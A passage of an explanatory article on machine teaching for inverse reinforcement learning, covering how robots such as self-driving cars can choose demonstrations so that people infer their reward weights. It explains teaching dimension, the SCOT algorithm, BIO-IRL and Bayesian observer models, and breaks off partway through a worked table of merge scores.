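# Machine teaching for revealing a robot's objective: how a robot can choose demonstrations that show people what it values

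## What it means for a robot to show its objective

In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the right answer picks examples that will lead a learner to it. Researchers in human-robot interaction use this idea to make robots easier to predict. The robot picks examples of its own behaviour to show a person. The person works out from them what the robot is trying to achieve, and uses that to predict what it will do next. Most of the experiments so far use simulated cars or small grid worlds.

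A standard example comes from *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017). A self-driving car has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn, but another car is in the lane it needs. It brakes suddenly and merges behind that car. This may surprise or even frighten a passenger who is new to the car, but a passenger who knows that it puts safety far above speed would have expected it, since the alternative was to accelerate and cut in front.

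Other people are in the same position as passengers. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) mentions an engineer who must certify a delivery robot for rough terrain, and the owner of a robot vacuum who wonders how much clutter to clear off the floor before switching it on. In shared assembly work, robots often halt when a person steps into their workspace, and *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) points out that workers who can anticipate the robot cause fewer of these stops.

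### The objective and its parts

An environment is a specific situation in which the robot acts. For a car, it includes the lanes, the paths of the other cars and the car's starting position. A state is the condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

The robots in this literature compare the trajectories open to them by a score and take the one that scores highest. The rule that produces the score is the robot's objective, or reward function. It has two ingredients. Features are the quantities that matter to the task, such as closeness to other cars, hard acceleration or distance from the goal. Weights say how much each feature counts, and whether it counts for or against. To get the score, multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results:

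R = θ · φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ

φ (phi) is the list of features and θ (theta) is the list of weights. For a whole trajectory ξ (xi), the robot adds up the features over all the time steps to get φ(ξ), sometimes counting later steps a little less. The optimal trajectory in an environment E is the one with the largest θ · φ(ξ) of all those possible in E. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used this weighted sum for tasks like driving, where people find it hard to write down exactly how they trade off different considerations. A weighted sum can still express complicated objectives, because each feature can be as complicated as the designer likes.

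*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) uses a delivery robot in a small grid world whose objective has three weighted features: whether it drops the package at the destination (26), whether it enters mud (−3) and how many actions it takes (−1 each). In one environment, the robot takes ten actions, including two to go around a patch of mud, and scores 26 − 10 = 16. It goes around because the direct route through the mud would take eight actions and score 26 − 3 − 8 = 15. If the detour had taken four extra actions, the robot would have gone through the mud.

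A policy is the rule that determines what the robot does in every state. Narayan's examples are a vacuum that reverses when it comes to stairs and a car that stops for pedestrians. The policy follows from the objective. For example, a large reward for dirt and a larger penalty for falling downstairs may together produce a vacuum that takes the long way to dirt near the top step. A demonstration is an optimal trajectory that the robot shows to an observer. The optimal trajectory changes from one environment to the next but the objective stays the same, so several demonstrations can all provide evidence about the same set of weights.

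### From behaviour back to objective

Planning derives behaviour from an objective, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the objective from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The observer assumes that the behaviour serves some objective well and tries to work out which one.

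One way to make this precise is Bayes' rule, which Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented in 2016, use as their model of an observer. In the notation above it reads:

P(θ | ξ) = P(ξ | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(ξ | θ′) P(θ′)

P(θ) is how likely the observer thought the weights θ were before seeing the trajectory. P(ξ | θ) is the probability that a robot with those weights would produce the trajectory ξ. The denominator sums over every candidate set of weights θ′ so that the probabilities add up to one.

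Suppose a passenger initially thinks a car is equally likely to be cautious or aggressive, and expects a cautious car to brake and merge behind another vehicle nine times out of ten, but an aggressive car to do so only once in ten. After seeing the car brake and merge behind, the passenger should put the probability that it is cautious at (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 90%.

On an empty highway, the same car drives at the speed limit and stays in its lane, whatever its trade-off between efficiency and keeping away from other cars. Both candidate trade-offs predict that trajectory equally well, so the passenger still gives each a 50% probability, whether they watch for a minute or an hour. A lane change into an empty lane is equally uninformative. Huang and colleagues conclude that someone who mostly sees a car in easy traffic will struggle to anticipate what it does in hard traffic,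 however long they have been riding in it.

Even an informative demonstration is consistent with a range of objectives. Suppose an observer of the delivery robot's detour already knows that each action carries a penalty of 1. The detour took two extra actions, so the mud penalty must be at least 2. The whole trip took ten actions, so the delivery must be worth at least 10, or the robot would have done better to give up at once. The detour sets no upper limit on either value, so the mud penalty could be 3 or 50. Researchers call the set of all weights under which a demonstration is optimal its behavioural equivalence class. To narrow this class, the robot needs a different environment. Lee and colleagues describe one in which two patches of mud make the detour four actions long. An observer who has seen only the first demonstration might well expect another detour, but the robot drives straight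 through, and the observer learns that the mud penalty is at most 4.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity about an objective that further observation can remove from ambiguity that it never can. Some of the permanent ambiguity comes from scale, since doubling every weight doubles every score but leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. In their setting, where each state has its own reward, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the objective either, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. If every state has the same reward, any behaviour is optimal, so no behaviour can rule that objective out. In practice, an observer who believes the robot is trying to do something can dismiss this possibility.

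Ambiguity about an objective is removable when the possible objectives really differ but the environments seen so far don't reveal the difference. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a walled grid in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may find only x rewarding, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and choose shortest paths that run through y where it can. Its behaviour in one grid can't show which is true. If the walls are rearranged so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the agent heads for y, which shows that y is rewarding and roughly how it compares with x. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can set up any environment can identify the objective to any chosen precision, apart from its units and the degenerate case. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.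 This result is an ideal limit, because it requires an observer who reasons perfectly and has complete control over how the world works, but it shows that the way to resolve ambiguous behaviour is to choose the right environments.

### The robot's problem

In Amin and Singh's setting the learner chooses the environments, but in machine teaching the teacher, here the robot, chooses them. The robot knows the true weights, θ*. The observer knows which features matter and how the world works, but not the weights. The robot shows its optimal trajectory in each of a series of environments E₁, …, Eₙ, chosen so that the observer ends up giving θ* as high a probability as possible. To choose the series, the robot needs a learner model, which is an assumption about how the observer's beliefs change with each demonstration. The 2017 driving study compared several such models.

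The assumption that the observer already knows the features is strong. A new passenger has no particular reason to think that a car's objective depends on how much it turns. Huang and colleagues left for later work the question of how a robot and a person might come to agree on the features.

The robot can choose the environment in which it acts, but it must act optimally there. The observer learns through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which assumes that behaviour serves the objective, so a defensive car that cut somebody off to make its lesson more vivid would teach the wrong weights. But if a cautious car and an aggressive car would behave the same way in every available environment, optimal demonstrations cannot show which of the two the robot is.

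Human teachers don't have to act optimally. Ho and colleagues gave 58 people a grid of coloured tiles on which each of three colours was either safe or lost them points. Participants who were told only to do the task took efficient routes to the goal. Those who knew that another person would watch and learn from them wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. These detours didn't help them reach the goal, but an ordinary IRL algorithm learned the tile values better from them than from the efficient routes. A robot that must act optimally cannot loop, but it can look for a grid in which the shortest route crosses the orange tiles and a slightly longer one avoids them, so that its ordinary choice of route shows whether orange is safe.

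Robots can also alter their motion to help an observer. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) call motion legible if it lets the observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. For example, a robot hand reaching for a green object may bend away from a red one beside it. The bend reveals only the goal in that scene, and it departs from the direct reach that people expect. A robot that instead chooses which situations to demonstrate can move as it normally would, and its motion reveals a trade-off that also applies in other scenes.

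In most earlier work on IRL, such as Abbeel and Ng's, an expert performs a task like driving and a machine infers the expert's objective. Huang and colleagues had already proposed swapping these roles in a 2016 workshop paper, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*. When the robot teaches, it has the weights of its objective as numbers and can compute what it would do in thousands of environments before choosing a handful to show. The person learning from it sees a car from the outside and cannot reliably tell an optimal trajectory from one that falls just short, so a sequence of demonstrations that suits a learner who reasons perfectly may suit a person badly.

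### What counts as success

A robot has shown its objective when people can predict what it will do in situations they have not seen. Huang and colleagues state that people need only a qualitative grasp of the trade-offs, and do not have to write down the equation for the objective or assign the correct reward to a given behaviour. Studies therefore show participants a new environment and ask them to pick out the robot's trajectory from several, or to draw it.

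This standard also has theoretical support. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited data of a given kind can fit several reward functions, and that this is harmless if they all lead to the same result. For example, if a passenger thinks the penalty for mud, or for a near miss, is 3.2 when it is really 3, the mistake doesn't matter unless the two numbers lead to different behaviour. But the reward functions have to agree in the environments the person will actually meet. If they agree only in the ones the robot has shown, the person can follow every demonstration perfectly and still get the next merge wrong. A fair test therefore has to use new environments, including some in which the remaining reward functions lead to different behaviour.

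Giving people the exact weights would not be enough either. Lee and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to work out optimal behaviour from a list of numbers, especially when there are many features or when a feature, such as aggressiveness in driving, is hard to define. In the usual account of human prediction, people infer what an agent is after and then work out what an agent with that aim would do, so learning the objective is only the first step. In an example from Lee and colleagues in 2021, a manager sees a new employee arrive on time every day, infers that the employee cares about punctuality, and expects them to be on time for other work events too.

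The manager might have made the same prediction without inferring an objective, using only the record of "always on time so far". Imitation learning works this way, predicting from similar cases seen before. Its predictions match those based on an inferred objective when the new situation resembles the old ones, but differ when it doesn't. For example, an observer who has seen the delivery robot avoid mud once, and simply copies, will expect it to avoid mud again, even if the detour is so long that the robot's objective favors crossing the mud.

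## Choosing examples for machine learners, 1995 to 2019

A teacher can choose good examples only if it knows how the learner will use them. Computer scientists therefore started with programs as learners, since they can write down exactly how a program learns. They also started with concepts to teach that were much simpler than a robot's objective.

### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how many examples a helpful teacher has to show. (The journal version came out in 1995.) The target in their setting is a concept, a rule that labels every possible item positive or negative. The learner starts with a list of candidate concepts and crosses off any that disagree with an example. A teaching sequence is a set of correctly labelled examples that leaves only the target on the list. Some concepts take more examples than others. The teaching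 dimension of a list C is the number that the hardest concept takes when the teacher chooses as well as possible:

TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

A learner has to find a threshold on a line of n points, where points at or above the threshold are positive and points below it are negative. However long the line is, a teacher needs only two examples, the last negative point and the first positive one, because only one threshold fits both. A learner without a teacher can ask about the middle point, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. This takes about log₂ n questions, or 10 for a thousand points and 20 for a million. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) adds a learner who gets random examples. To locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, that learner needs on the order of 1,000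 of them.

A learner that picks its own questions needs at least as many of them as the teaching dimension to identify the hardest concept. Goldman and Kearns prove this by noting that once the answers have identified the target, the questions and answers together form a teaching sequence, which can't be shorter than the shortest one for that target.

Teaching can still take many examples. Suppose a learner knows that at most one of 100 switches is broken. If number 37 is broken, the teacher only has to show that switch. If they all work, the teacher has to show all 100, because a learner who has seen 99 working switches can still believe that the last one is broken. The teaching dimension of these 101 concepts is therefore 100, the highest possible, but it would be 1 without the concept "they all work".

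In this theory, the examples have to work for every learner whose conclusions are consistent with the examples. Otherwise, the teacher and learner could agree on a code, such as showing switch 37 to mean "the answer is concept 37", and every lesson would take one example. The rule suits a robot and its passenger because they have no such code.

Goldman and Kearns also showed that finding the shortest teaching sequence is the same task as set cover, a well-known problem. Each example rules out some wrong concepts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. A fast greedy method picks the example that rules out the most wrong concepts, then the one that rules out the most of those remaining, and so on. The number of examples it picks is within a logarithmic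 factor of the minimum.

### Teaching as an optimisation problem

Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, stated the problem for learning algorithms in general: given the algorithm and the target, find the best training set. Zhu and colleagues later wrote one version of it like this:

minimise Cost(D) subject to Risk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ = Learn(D)

D is the set of examples, and θ̂ is what the learner concludes from them. The risk measures how far θ̂ falls short of what the teacher wanted, and ε is the largest shortfall the teacher will accept. The cost is usually the number of examples, but it can also reflect how hard each one is for a person to absorb. In one special case, the learner keeps a list of consistent concepts, the cost is the number of examples, and the teacher accepts only exact identification. The minimum cost is then the number of examples that Goldman and Kearns's theory assigns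 to that target. The teacher can instead fix a budget and minimise the risk, which suits a robot whose passenger will watch at most five demonstrations.

The line "θ̂ = Learn(D)" makes the strong assumption that the teacher knows the learning algorithm. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that estimates the slope of a line through the origin. If the true slope is 1, the point (1, 1) is enough for a learner that simply fits the data. Many learning algorithms, however, pull their estimates towards zero to avoid fitting a few data points too closely. One such method, ridge regression, estimates the slope from a single point (x, y) as xy / (x² + λ), where λ sets the strength of the pull. With λ = 1, the point (1, 1) gives a slope of ½, so the teacher needs a different point, such as (1, 2). If the teacher assumes that λ is 1 when it is really 2, the learner will estimate a slope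 of ⅔ from (1, 2).

That teacher got its result by showing a point that isn't on the line. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a lying teacher, who may attach any label to an example, from an honest one, who must use the correct label. They also separate teachers who can construct any example from those who must pick from an existing pool. A robot that shows only optimal trajectories is honest, and its pool is the set of environments it can act in, so it can correct for the learner's habits only by choosing which environments to use.

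### What one action reveals about an objective

A robot can teach its objective only by showing actions, not by labeling points as positive or negative. An action is evidence about the objective's weights because the robot preferred it to the alternatives.

Write μ(s, a) for the feature totals that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Each step counts slightly less than the one before, by a factor γ. The expected score is θ · μ(s, a). If an optimal robot takes action a when it could have taken action b, then θ · μ(s, a) is at least as large as θ · μ(s, b), so

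θ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

The bracket contains only numbers that describe the two options, so the inequality restricts the weights. With two features, a set of weights is a point on a plane, and the inequality keeps the points on one side of a straight line through the origin. With more features, the line becomes a flat surface, and the remaining side is called a half-space. The delivery robot's detour gave a constraint of this kind, a mud penalty of at least 2. A robot with four actions to choose from produces three constraints every time it acts, one for each action it passed over.

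Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on these constraints, which go back to Ng and Russell's work in 2000. Together, the constraints define the behavioural equivalence class of a policy π:

BEC(π) = { θ : θ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every state s, optimal action a and alternative b }

A demonstration provides constraints only from the states it passes through, so its equivalence class contains the policy's class and is often larger. The teacher tries to remove the excess. Once the two classes match, almost any weights the learner picks will reproduce the robot's policy in that environment. The exceptions are weights that make every action equally good, which Brown and Niekum assume the learner avoids, and weights exactly on a boundary, where two actions tie.

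Calculating μ(s, b) requires knowing what the robot would do after taking b, which the teacher knows because it knows the policy. A learner who has seen only a few demonstrations would have to work this out separately for each candidate objective. The half-spaces are therefore the teacher's estimate of what the learner can conclude.

Brown and Niekum illustrate the method with a grid of two rows and three columns. The top left cell ends the task, the top middle cell is grey, and the other cells are white. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and γ is 0.9. From the top right corner, the short way to the end runs through the grey cell. The robot instead goes down, along the bottom row and up again, which takes it through five white cells. Writing θ_w for the weight of a white cell and θ_g for that of the grey one, this choice implies

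θ_w (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ θ_w + γθ_g + γ²θ_w

which simplifies to (1 + γ² + γ³) θ_w ≥ θ_g, or 2.539 θ_w ≥ θ_g. Both weights must also be zero or negative, or the robot would put off finishing in order to collect more reward. If a white cell costs 1 point, then, the grey cell costs at least 2.539. (Without discounting, the figure would be 3.) These conditions describe the equivalence class of the whole policy, so one demonstration from the top right corner teaches everything there is to learn in this grid.

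A demonstration that starts in the middle of the bottom row teaches much less. The robot goes left and then up. It could have gone up through the grey cell and then left, which is just as short, so its choice shows only that grey is no better than white. A penalty of 1.5 for grey would fit this demonstration perfectly, but a learner who inferred that penalty would go straight through the grey cell from the top right corner. The robot follows the same policy in both demonstrations, and only the starting cell differs.

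### Shrinking the space of possible weights

In 2012 Cakmak and Lopes, in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, presented an algorithm that selects the most informative demonstrations automatically. It treats the region of weights that satisfy all the constraints so far as the learner's uncertainty and tries to make the volume of this region as small as possible. To estimate the volume, it scatters N random points over a box in which every weight lies between −1 and 1, and counts how many fall inside the region:

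G(D) = (number of points that satisfy every constraint from D) / N

At each step it adds the trajectory that lowers G(D) the most, and it stops when G(D) falls below a threshold that the user sets.

Brown and Niekum found that this method tends to stop too soon. A small volume of remaining weights doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since it can include some that lead to a different policy. A threshold that suits one environment may be too loose for another, and if it is too strict, the algorithm never stops. Random sampling also becomes unreliable as the number of features grows, because the remaining region may be so thin that none of the random points land in it. The estimate then drops to zero even though uncertainty remains.

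Ties cause a more serious failure. Suppose two actions are equally good in some state and the robot demonstrates both. The first demonstration implies θ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 and the second implies the reverse, so the expression must equal zero. The remaining weights then lie on a flat surface, which has no volume, so the algorithm's estimate of the remaining uncertainty is zero however large the surface is. Worse, the algorithm favours ties. Once a demonstration has passed through a state with two best actions, showing the other one brings the estimate to zero, and no other choice can lower it further. In one of Brown and Niekum's grids, the algorithm stopped in this way before it had shown anything from the upper right corner, so the learner had no evidence about how two of the colours compared.

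### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum's alternative does without volumes. The policy's equivalence class has a definite list of boundaries, and a set of demonstrations teaches the policy if it produces all of them. The teacher therefore needs the fewest demonstrations that cover the list, which is the set cover problem again. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has five steps:

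1. Find the optimal policy for the true weights, and calculate μ(s, a) for every state and action.
2. Write down all the half-space constraints that define the policy's equivalence class.
3. Delete the redundant ones. A constraint is redundant if the others already imply it, and linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can check this quickly.
4. Generate the robot's trajectories from every possible starting state, and note which of the remaining constraints each one produces.
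5. Pick the trajectory that covers the most uncovered constraints, and repeat until none are left.

In the six-cell grid, the third step leaves two constraints. The trajectory from the top right corner covers both, so SCOT shows that one and stops. The part that takes the most computation, working out how to act optimally, happens only once. A direct search would have to run an IRL algorithm on every possible set of demonstrations.

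Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a state-action pair, meaning one state and the action the robot takes there. A standard IRL algorithm then learned weights from the chosen pairs, and the researchers counted the states in which the resulting policy took a wrong action.

| Method | Pairs shown | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
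|---|---|---|---|
| Volume minimisation, 100,000 points | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume minimisation, 1 million points | 6.7 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume minimisation, 10 million points | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0 |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1.0 |

SCOT did better than volume minimisation partly because it showed about twice as many pairs. Even random pairs did better than volume minimisation once there were enough of them. The comparison with random pairs is the best test of SCOT's choices, because both methods showed almost the same number of pairs. Errors fell from about 10% with random pairs to under 1% with SCOT. Without the step that deletes redundant constraints, SCOT showed nearly four times as many pairs for practically the same result.

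In a second test, Brown and Niekum varied the number of features on 6 × 6 grids and used policies without ties, which removes the worst problem for volume minimisation. SCOT correctly selected more demonstrations as the number of features rose. The number selected by volume minimisation levelled off and was too low once there were ten features or more.

SCOT is also a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. On 100 random 10 × 10 grids, Brown and Niekum compared it with three strategies for asking an expert what to do. One strategy, which asks about the state where the learner is least sure of the right action, did no better in the long run than asking at random. Another asks where a wrong guess could lose the most reward, and its results came close to those of SCOT, which chooses demonstrations with knowledge of the objective.

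### How close SCOT comes to the minimum

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest possible set of demonstrations. This factor, about 0.63, can't literally describe the size of the set, because no complete set can be smaller than the smallest one. It comes from a related problem, choosing a fixed number of sets to cover as much as possible, where the greedy method always covers at least 63% of what the best choice would.

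SCOT adds demonstrations greedily until they cover every constraint on its list. If no demonstration covers more than m constraints, the standard guarantee is that the greedy method uses at most 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/m times the minimum number of demonstrations, a factor that is roughly the natural logarithm of m. A state-action pair with four possible actions yields at most three constraints, so the factor is 1.83. A trajectory of 20 steps could yield up to 60, which raises the factor to about 4.7. If the robots in the 20-grid comparison had four moves, as in the six-cell example, then the minimum needed to cover SCOT's list was at least 9.4 pairs on average, compared with the 17.2 that SCOT used.

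Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, study a closely related problem in which the learner imitates demonstrations, choosing actions by a weighted score. They prove that finding the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches this learner is NP-hard, but that the greedy method finds a set within a factor of log(|A| − 1) of the smallest size, where |A| is the number of actions. In practice the greedy method often does better than this bound. In one game, the player must pick the most valuable diamond from six slots, taking the rightmost if there is a tie. Out of 15,624 possible boards, the algorithm found two that teach the whole rule. In another family of problems, where they could calculate the true minimum, it found the minimum every time.

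If a passenger will watch only three demonstrations, SCOT's first three cover at least 63% as many constraints as the best three could. But covering most of the constraints doesn't guarantee mostly correct behaviour, since a missing constraint may be the one that matters at the next merge.

The guarantee also depends on the learner. Brown and Niekum prove that three common families of IRL algorithm enforce every half-space constraint, provided that the learner treats the demonstrations as free of error. Bayesian IRL, for example, makes the probability of an action a in state s proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the best total score available after that action. As α goes to infinity, the learner treats the demonstrations as error-free and gives zero probability to any objective under which the action falls even slightly short of the best. With a smaller α, objectives under which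 the action is only slightly worse than the best remain plausible, as they may well for a human observer.

### Learners who know that someone is teaching them

So far the learner has taken each example at face value, but a learner who knows that a teacher picked the examples can also learn from the choice. With the 100 switches, a learner who expects a helpful teacher to point out any broken switch can conclude that they all work if the teacher points out none. The lesson then takes no examples instead of 100. Zhu and colleagues describe a general version of this idea, in which teacher and learner share an order of preference among the concepts, so the teacher only has to rule out those that rank above the target.

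The tile experiment by Ho and colleagues, which they first presented in 2016, was a test of a mathematical model of such a teacher. In the model, the teacher prefers trajectories that lead an observer using Bayes' rule to give the true weights a high probability, P(θ | ξ):

P_show(ξ | θ) ∝ P(θ | ξ)^α

At α = 0 the teacher picks trajectories at random, and as α increases, the teacher favors the most convincing ones more strongly. Ho and colleagues explain the idea with the concept "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely as random draws, but someone who sees only the first will probably think the concept is "the number 2".

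In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. About half were told only to reach the correct goal, and the others knew that a partner would watch their moves to find out where the reward was. To reach a goal up and to the right, a player could go right first or up first. Going right first could also suggest that the goal was in the lower right corner, so the model predicts that teachers will go up first. For the two goals where routes differed in how much they revealed, teachers took the more revealing route in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. Teachers did this even though reaching the goal would have shown the partner where the reward was anyway. They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

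In the tile experiment, people who were showing returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. Both groups earned about the same number of points because safe tiles and extra steps carried no penalty, so the result is limited evidence about tasks that penalize detours. The IRL algorithm that learned better from the showing group did not model the demonstrator as a teacher, so the gain came entirely from better examples. Ho and colleagues left open whether a learner that took the teacher's intention into account could gain more.

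Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan proposed in 2016, models the teacher and the learner together. Brown and Niekum describe it as a treatment of optimal teaching as a cooperative game for two players. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does. The reward lost by teaching can therefore be compared directly with the reward gained from it. Suppose that one action earns the person 10 points but leaves the robot to guess between two jobs, one worth 6 points and the other worth nothing. The expected total is 13. If another action earns only 8 points but reveals the right job, the total is 14, and the person should take it. The person's best behaviour in this game can differ from what would be best alone, and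 a robot that assumes otherwise will misinterpret it. The game is also broader than Brown and Niekum's question, because its goal is the highest joint reward rather than the smallest set of demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum built a learner that makes use of the teacher's choices. They call it Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL, or BIO-IRL. An ordinary Bayesian learner asks how well each candidate objective explains the demonstrated actions. BIO-IRL also asks whether a good teacher with that objective would have chosen these demonstrations:

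P(D | θ) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(D, θ)) × Π P(a | s, θ)

The product on the right comes from ordinary Bayesian IRL and has one term for each demonstrated action. To calculate the gap for a candidate θ, the learner runs SCOT as if θ were the true objective and takes as many demonstrations as it has received. It then scores both the SCOT demonstrations and the received ones on how closely they match the boundaries of the equivalence class for θ. A large difference between the two scores counts against the candidate. The number λ represents how confident the learner is that it has a good teacher, and at λ = 0 BIO-IRL becomes ordinary Bayesian IRL.

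In an example with a row of orange, white and black cells, several policies remain possible after one demonstration, and an ordinary Bayesian learner assigns them equal probability. BIO-IRL favours the policy that treats orange and black as equally good and both as better than white. If the robot had preferred black to the other colours, a good teacher would have shown a path from the far left all the way to the right. The teacher did not show this, so BIO-IRL gives that preference less weight.

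Brown and Niekum also tested BIO-IRL on a simulated table where a robot moves balls into one of four bins. Over 50 random objectives, BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than the ordinary method did. However, SCOT had chosen those demonstrations, so the learner's assumptions about its teacher were correct. If a teacher chose demonstrations casually, the learner could go wrong by treating meaningless omissions as informative. A similar mismatch occurred with the slope learner, but there the teacher made the mistake by assuming the wrong λ.

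### Several environments and kinds of feedback

SCOT finds the best demonstrations within one environment, but a robot's objective has to carry over to others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to many environments at once. In its setting a person teaches a machine, but the constraints on the weights have the same form.

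They prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the objective ambiguous, just as an hour on an empty highway does. The differences in feature totals between possible trajectories span only some directions in the space of weights, and changing the weights perpendicular to all of those directions doesn't affect any comparison. A second environment that adds a new direction can expose an error in the inferred weights. Amin and Singh had reached a similar conclusion for learners who choose their own environments.

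Larian and colleagues also compare demonstrations with three other kinds of feedback. In a comparison, the teacher says which of two trajectories is better. In a correction, the teacher improves a trajectory that the learner has produced, and in an emergency stop, the teacher halts one before it gets worse. With five pieces of feedback of each kind in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights the most, because each one shows that a trajectory is better than many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them the most. A demonstration shows that the best route is better than the rest, but not which of two bad routes is worse, and this can matter in a new environment where the best route is blocked.

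Their algorithm, Hierarchical SCOT, uses the greedy method first to choose the environments that together offer the most constraints, and then to choose feedback within them. The researchers tested it on 50 versions of a 6 × 6 grid and 50 layouts of a small world with lava, in each case keeping ten environments for testing only. They measured regret, the reward that the learner's policy loses under the true objective compared with the optimal policy. Hierarchical SCOT brought regret in the unseen environments to zero in the grids and close to zero in the lava world, for every kind of feedback. The same amount of feedback spread at random over the environments left more regret in both. With demonstrations alone, the algorithm achieved these results with an average of 4.3 grids and 5.5 lava layouts.

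Random selection is a weak baseline, and the study did not include a version of SCOT that stays in a single well-chosen environment. All the test worlds were small, and actions in them always had predictable results. The algorithm assumes an expert teacher who never makes mistakes. Larian and colleagues name noisy human feedback and continuous domains as the next problems to solve.

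## A car that models its observer: the 2017 formulation

In 2012, Cakmak and Lopes assumed a learner who can always tell an optimal trajectory from one that falls just short, which people often can't do. In the 2017 driving study, Huang and colleagues also chose demonstrations to suit a learner, but they tried several learners who make this kind of mistake alongside the perfect one. The car chooses different demonstrations for each learner model, and the model that most resembles people should produce the demonstrations that teach them best.

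### The observer's belief

The observer starts from a prior belief P(θ) and updates it by Bayes' rule as the car shows its optimal trajectories ξ₁*, …, ξₙ* in the environments E₁, …, Eₙ:

P(θ | ξ₁*, …, ξₙ*) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁* | θ) × … × P(ξₙ* | θ)

The sign ∝ means that the observer rescales the results so that they add up to one. The weights θ alone determine what the car does in a given environment, so someone who knew them would learn nothing about the next merge from having seen the last one. Each demonstration therefore contributes its own factor.

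In this notation, the car's goal is to

maximise P(θ* | ξ₁*, …, ξₙ*) over E₁, …, Eₙ

Huang's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), gives the method in more detail and derives this goal from a more general one. Suppose the robot earns a reward for each demonstration equal to the rise in the logarithm of the observer's belief in θ*. When these rewards are added up over a lesson, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the logarithm of the final belief minus that of the initial one. The robot can't change the initial belief, so it earns the most by making the final one as high as it can. A lesson that confuses the observer halfway through therefore earns the same total reward as any other that ends with the same belief in θ*.

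The first test of this in the thesis uses a small grid with a dark blue goal worth 10 points, a light blue goal worth 1, and grey squares that carry a penalty of 10. The observer doesn't know which goal is worth more or whether grey squares carry a penalty, so there are four candidate objectives. A robot that starts next to the dark blue goal steps onto it, and the observer learns nothing about grey squares. A robot that starts next to the light blue goal walks around the grey squares to the dark blue goal instead. After seeing that one trajectory, the observer puts nearly all of its belief on the right candidate.

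The method still needs a formula for P(ξ* | θ), the probability the observer would assign to the trajectory if the car had weights θ. The learner models differ only in this formula.

### The exact learner

An exact learner gives the trajectory a probability of 1 if it is optimal under θ, and 0 if it is not:

P(ξ* | θ) = 1 if θ · φ(ξ*) ≥ θ · φ(ξ) for every trajectory ξ possible in E, and 0 otherwise

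These are the half-space constraints of the earlier algorithms, applied to whole trajectories. If all the candidates start out equally likely, those that a demonstration doesn't eliminate remain equally likely.

Take a car that has to merge into a lane where another car is driving, and that scores each option as

R = −c × closeness − delay

The observer knows that c is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 and considers all four equally likely. The true value is 1. In situation A, merging ahead of the other car has a closeness of 0.6 and a delay of 0.1, while merging behind it has a closeness of 0.2 and a delay of 0.7. In situation B the gap ahead is tighter, so merging ahead has a closeness of 0.9 and a delay of 0.1, against 0.1 and 0.7 for merging behind. The scores are:

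| c | A, ahead | A, behind | B, ahead | B, behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.80 | −0.55 | −0.75 |
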